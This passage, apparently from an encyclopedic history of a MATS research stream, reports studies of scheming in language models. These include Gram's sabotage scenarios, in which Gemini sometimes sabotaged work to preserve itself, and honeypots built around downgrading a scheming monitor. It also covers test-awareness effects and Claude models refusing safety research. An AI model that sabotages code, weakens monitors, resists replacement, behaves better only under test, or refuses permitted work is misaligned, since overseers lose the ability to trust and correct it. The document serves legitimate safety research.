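Some evidence from language models fits this account. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models problems that required choosing repeatedly among buttons with unknown average rewards. When the record of past choices contained many repetitions of one button, the smallest model pressed that button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the largest did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from training on prediction. Reinforcement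 learning on the models' own reasoning and choices made them explore more and act more often on what they had worked out, although they still explored too little.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on long tasks that comes closer to the mechanism in the scholars' paper. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. They then altered the record of each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the more errors the model made at turn 100. A predictor would behave this way if it treated those answers as evidence that it was continuing the work of someone careless at arithmetic.

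Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering were unaffected. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, so the result may support the scholars' remedy. The reasoning itself may also be the cause. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) attributes the result to "thinking mode", a setting that users can switch on or off in the Qwen3 models used in the experiment. A model that works out the total from scratch has less need to infer from earlier answers how good the next one should be.

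There is also reason to expect incoherence to survive some reinforcement learning. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues had found that deep reinforcement learning tends to work when the best move for an agent that will play randomly afterwards is also the best move for one that will play perfectly. The left-or-right game doesn't meet this condition, because left is better before random play and right is better before perfect play. In 140 small random MDPs, Karwowski and Douglas found that incoherence was higher where the two kinds of best move differed more often, though the correlation was moderate (0.40). They left experiments on Decision Transformers and similar models for later.

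The scholars do not seem to have presented the paper in a forum post, but Douglas returned to the subject in a forum comment in early 2026. He described a model's implicit prediction of its own later choices as "an extremely crude form of identity". He added that people often ask what someone would do in their position when they should ask what would work, and that correcting the error completely amounts to searching through all possible futures, which can take a lot of resources.

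The paper says little about power-seeking, the project's original subject, but the two topics are related. Extra options are valuable to an agent only if it will use them well later. An agent that chooses as though its later moves will be random should therefore undervalue extra options, and so have less reason to avoid shutdown than the near-optimal agents in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. Retraining would correct this incompetence, but it would also give the agent more reason to avoid shutdown.

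Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes keep the limitations on purpose, by choosing training data that leave a powerful model mistaken about what it can control or which long plans it could carry out. The scholars did not test this. The limitations would also be hard to maintain, because developers retrain models on the models' own actions to make them more useful, and by the scholars' theorem enough of that retraining removes the mistake.

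## 2025 to 2026: the stream turns to tests for scheming

The stream's first two papers proved theorems about idealized agents. Krakovna later shifted the stream to experiments on large language models and to the study of scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with its developer's intentions. AI companies now use models as coding agents, including for safety research, so a scheming model could weaken the code meant to detect it.

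### From one team to a joint stream

MATS does not date its stream descriptions, but their contents suggest an order. The earliest is probably the one for conceptual research on deceptive alignment and the design of realistic tests for scheming. Scholars would work in London as a single team.

A nearly identical description, apparently for the MATS 10 cohort, allows for more than one team. MATS has run about two cohorts a year since the winter of 2021–22, so the tenth is the Summer 2026 cohort. MATS planned it for June to August and expected it to be the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

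The projects for that cohort were propensity evaluations, which test whether a model tends to do something, as opposed to whether it can. MATS lists three example directions:

- Build honeypots, meaning tests that give a model a realistic opportunity to misbehave which its task gives it no reason to take. They should resemble normal use so closely that the model does not suspect a test.
- Test for instrumental goals other than self-preservation, such as acquiring resources or protecting the model's current goals from change.
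- Find out how a model's behaviour depends on the kind of test it believes it is in, and whether researchers can usefully influence that belief.

Krakovna asked for people who could write good code quickly and navigate a codebase that others had partly written, whereas the 2023 projects had needed people who could prove theorems about MDPs. Applicants also had to know the literature on deceptive alignment and on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low. She wanted scholars who could think of informative experiments, write clearly, admit mistakes and commit to the team's direction even after disagreeing with it.

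Krakovna then mentored in a joint stream with others from Google DeepMind. MATS's *Victoria Krakovna (GDM stream)* lists loss of control as the stream's subject and refers applicants to project ideas from MATS 10, so the stream must come after MATS 10. It may belong to the program that ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026, or to the one after. Krakovna used to discuss project ideas with her scholars, but the joint stream now proposes and distributes the projects.

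MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes how fellows are matched with projects. Shortly before the program starts, the mentors share a list of projects, each with a primary mentor and sometimes a secondary one. Fellows read about the projects, ask the mentors questions and rank their favourites. They can also name preferred teammates or mentors. The organizers then form teams of two or three that satisfy these preferences as well as possible. A fellow in this stream may therefore work mainly with someone other than Krakovna.

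The example projects cover a wider range of topics than Krakovna's earlier ones. Some would measure whether models can reason deceptively, reason in ways people cannot read, or hide messages in ordinary text. Others would extend honeypots beyond research sabotage, or design them to rely only on a model's actions, not its written reasoning. A third group is about ways to monitor models and limit the harm an untrustworthy one could do. The mentors also want more technical experience than Krakovna had asked for, including training language models and creating synthetic data, and they expect fellows to check and understand any code an AI writes for them.

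The past research listed in Krakovna's biography there now includes tests of dangerous capabilities along with her older topics. She had worked on those tests as recently as 2025.

### Whether models are able to scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong, Krakovna and several DeepMind colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They reasoned that a model needs two abilities to do serious harm by scheming. The first is stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. The second is situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about itself and its deployment and use them to reach a goal. They built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and none of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either.

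The tests support what the researchers call a scheming inability safety case. If a model fails them even when told what to achieve, it is very unlikely to succeed at harder scheming in real use without being caught. The argument's main advantage is that it assumes nothing about the model's goals. But it does assume that the tests are easier than real scheming. Outside reviewers who later examined DeepMind's case also found new problems that affected its scope and its use in decisions.

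The argument from inability also holds only while models fail the tests. Once models pass, developers need evidence about what the models tend to do. Krakovna and her colleagues addressed this in two papers from May 2026, which they summarize in a joint post, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*.

### Gram and its simulated scenarios

*Gram* ("Gauging Realistic Agentic Misbehavior"; Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) measures how often Gemini, Google's family of language models, commits sabotage in simulated deployments. Gram builds on Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, a language model called the auditor works from a short description of a scenario to simulate the environment of the model under test over many turns.

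Petri mixes several kinds of misbehaviour, including whistleblowing and compliance with harmful requests, which makes its results hard to interpret. Gram has 17 scenarios, all about sabotage by coding and research agents. In some, a misaligned model would have an incentive to preserve itself or seek power, while in others sabotage could help achieve a legitimate goal in a way the user did not intend.

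The researchers also changed the auditor's instructions. A standard Petri auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour, and sometimes writes the beginning of the model's response, including misaligned reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the model would have done by itself. To address this, Gram has an "observe" setting, in which the auditor only simulates the scenario and watches, as well as a "red team" setting closer to Petri's default.

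Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the simulated runs, and in up to 8% with the red-teaming auditor. These figures are averages over scenarios that the researchers chose, so they don't measure how often Gemini commits sabotage in real use. If every scenario had the same number of runs, an average of 2.4% could mean sabotage in 40% of one scenario's runs and none in the other sixteen scenarios.

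Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the cases to "overeagerness", which takes two forms. One is excessive role-playing, where Gemini recognizes that a scenario is fictional and plays the misaligned AI that seems to fit the story. The other is excessive goal-seeking, where it pursues its assigned goal past limits the user didn't state. Excessive goal-seeking is close to specification gaming and appears to get stronger as models become more capable. Gemini 3 models also produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5.

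The researchers built an investigator agent to find out what caused a particular case of misbehaviour. It first reconstructs the scenario as a fixed environment, with the same instructions and tools, and adjusts it until the misbehaviour recurs reliably. It then tests hypotheses about the cause by changing one feature at a time and running the model again.

In one scenario, Gemini had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and sometimes acted to preserve itself. The investigator found that removing a sentence that threatened replacement and mentioned "wiping model weights" cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing descriptions of the model as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" reduced sabotage further.

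The researchers say such findings help to distinguish real misalignment from misbehaviour caused by the prompt. The first change, removing the threat, does this poorly because it would leave a model with less reason to act whether it wanted to survive or was playing a part in a story about survival. The second change is more informative, because calling a model powerful gives it no new reason to protect itself but does suggest a familiar plot. Across Gram, more realistic environments and fewer nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero, which also fits the role-playing explanation.

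### Honeypots in Google's own code

The second paper, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, is narrower than Gram but more realistic. In many earlier tests, the model was threatened with imminent shutdown and had no harmless option. This paper's honeypots are coding tasks in the codebases that Google uses for its own alignment research. The researchers did not plant vulnerabilities, because the work itself gives the model an opportunity to weaken a safeguard.

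The tests come in two forms. In code review, the model checks a series of changes to a safety codebase for errors and proposes fixes and improvements, which gives it a chance to insert a bug. In agentic coding, it uses ordinary developer tools to build a feature in an isolated copy of the code, and could hide sabotage in that work. Sabotage in either test could not reach Google's production code.

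One review task includes an upgrade to the model that Google uses to detect scheming. An honest reviewer would check that the upgrade works. A scheming model that realized the detector watches models like itself would have a reason to find an excuse to go back to the older, weaker version.

The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.0 Pro Preview and 3.0 Flash, with and without two kinds of added prompt. A goal prompt gives the model a hidden aim, such as getting language models legal personhood. An agency prompt encourages the model to think about its own situation or to pursue goals with determination.

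| Added prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| None | No scheming by any of the three models |
| Agency prompt only | Rare scheming, with 2 of 10 prompt wordings and only by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Goal and agency prompts | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed and committed sabotage more often than at baseline in every honeypot |

Only two wordings produced scheming without a hidden goal, and the researchers had optimized both for situational awareness. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview needed less nudging and more readily played a role and took risks than 3.0 Pro Preview, which often ignored the added prompts.

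The bottom row of the table is a check on the tests, because if no model acted on the honeypots, they might just be too hard to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, given a hidden goal, served as a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study it. It found the opportunities and used them. Scheming and sabotage were most frequent in the tasks about the scheming monitor, where a misaligned model would have the most to gain.

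The researchers consider it strong evidence of misalignment if a model takes the bait without any added prompt. Not taking the bait is weaker evidence of alignment, and its strength depends on how often a misaligned model would take it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model never takes the bait. If a misaligned model would take it half the time, one test in which the model doesn't take it lowers the chance of misalignment to about 5%. If a misaligned model would take it only one time in twenty, the chance stays above 9%.

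The tests on model organisms do not show which of these is closer to the truth, because those models got their goals from a prompt just before the test. A model that acquired a hidden goal in training might wait for a safer opportunity. The researchers limit their conclusion to current Gemini models, which do not appear to be "coherently misaligned". They add that prompts can lead these models to scheme in sophisticated ways, and that overeagerness already makes it risky to let them work autonomously.

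### Evaluation awareness

A cautious scheming model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so all these results depend on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness was low in the honeypots, and the added prompts triggered most of it. The coding environments rarely triggered it, as one would expect, since their tasks were in effect real.

In Gram, Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognized a test, but sometimes it concluded that the test measured its skill at deception and tried to pass. In the honeypots, models also schemed more when they thought the researchers were testing their ability to scheme or expected them to care about self-preservation. The measured rate of sabotage can therefore be too low or too high, depending on what the model thinks is being tested.

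One forum commenter objected that the UK AI Security Institute had found much more awareness of being tested in similar evaluations. The institute had shown models a test transcript alongside one from real use and asked which was which. The commenter asked whether the Gemini researchers had tried this. They had not, but they expected it to give higher numbers for their tests too. They regarded such a figure as an upper bound, possibly a loose one, because picking the test out of a pair of transcripts is easier than recognizing a test seen alone.

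They also gave two reasons why the models the institute tested might mention being tested more often without being asked. The institute had adapted outside codebases to look like Anthropic's, while Google used its real ones, and Claude models are more aware of tests than Gemini models.

The institute's own work suggests that realistic surroundings are not enough to hide a test from a model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to do safety research. None of the models could reliably distinguish records of the simulation from records of real use, but the two Claude models could tell test scenarios from deployment when asked.

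A later study by the institute suggests that the tasks themselves probably reveal to models that they are being tested. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026), the study tested four newer Claude models in 270 scenarios and again found no unprompted sabotage. In 21.7% of the runs, one of them, Opus 4.7 Preview, spontaneously mentioned being tested. Even if a model never suspected a test, a true sabotage rate of 1.1% would produce no cases about one time in twenty if the model faced each scenario once.

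The institute also started models partway through tasks in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, which shows that this method can reveal behaviour that never appears when the model starts a task from the beginning. But every model identified all of these transcripts as tests when asked, and a model that can tell it did not write the earlier steps has less reason to correct them. Google's honeypots avoid the second problem because the model does all the work itself.

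### Role-play or misalignment

Other commenters asked whether the two kinds of overeagerness have the same cause. A model might give too little weight to unstated limits when its explicit instructions describe a dramatic situation. One of the researchers suspected that there are two mechanisms with no clear boundary between them. A model that is unsure whether its surroundings are real is also unsure what is at stake, and so how seriously to take an unstated limit.

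A commenter also asked how much of Gram's result came from trigger phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI", and whether avoiding them would remove the risk. The researcher replied that a model this sensitive to particular phrases is in effect misaligned, since people will not avoid every trigger. The researcher still considered the phrases useful to study, because doing so can show whether a model has persistent drives or misbehaves sporadically.

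This reply is convincing about the danger but doesn't establish why models commit sabotage. A developer has to prevent sabotage whatever its cause, but the right fix depends on the cause. Training on how to treat ambiguous situations may improve a model that plays along with fiction, but it might only teach a model with a lasting hidden goal to conceal that goal better.

The researcher was less certain why newer Gemini models reason more about scheming. Greater capability, worse alignment and more willingness to play a role probably all contribute, and unpublished evidence suggested that capability was not the only cause. The researcher also doubted that willingness to play a misaligned role differs much from being "a hair-trigger away from being misaligned". Asked whether awareness makes Gemini safer on balance, the researcher declined to give a single figure because the figure would depend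 heavily on which scenarios were chosen.

### What can be credited to scholars

The two papers of 2026 fit the stream's themes closely, but no MATS scholar is known to have worked on them. DeepMind credits Gram to three of its own researchers, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, and the post on the two papers does not mention MATS. The joint stream's mentors write that they have advised many of the projects on their list, which includes new kinds of honeypot, but they do not name the resulting papers or say who wrote them.

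*AutoHoney*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, could be mistaken for the stream's work because it covers a similar subject. It describes an automated way to generate honeypots and place them in real codebases. The experiments tested several leading models in four such codebases. The models received conflicting goals through their instructions, planted documentation or cues in the code. The presence of a goal, the severity of the threat and the scope of the task strongly predicted scheming, while urgency mattered little.

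Having a goal mattered more than what the goal was, and even an instruction to promote mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. This supports the doubt about model organisms, since a model that sabotages code to promote pencils is probably following its prompt rather than acting on its own values. As with Gemini, models that recognized a test usually schemed less, but some schemed anyway. The paper's abstract does not connect it with MATS or Krakovna.

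In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues varied features of the agent, such as its instructions and tools, and of its surroundings, such as the stakes and the degree of oversight. David Lindner, Gram's first author, worked on it with them, but it was a project of LASR Labs, a separate research program. From mid-September to mid-November 2026, MATS highlighted several papers by its fellows on hidden behaviour and monitoring, but none with Krakovna as an author.
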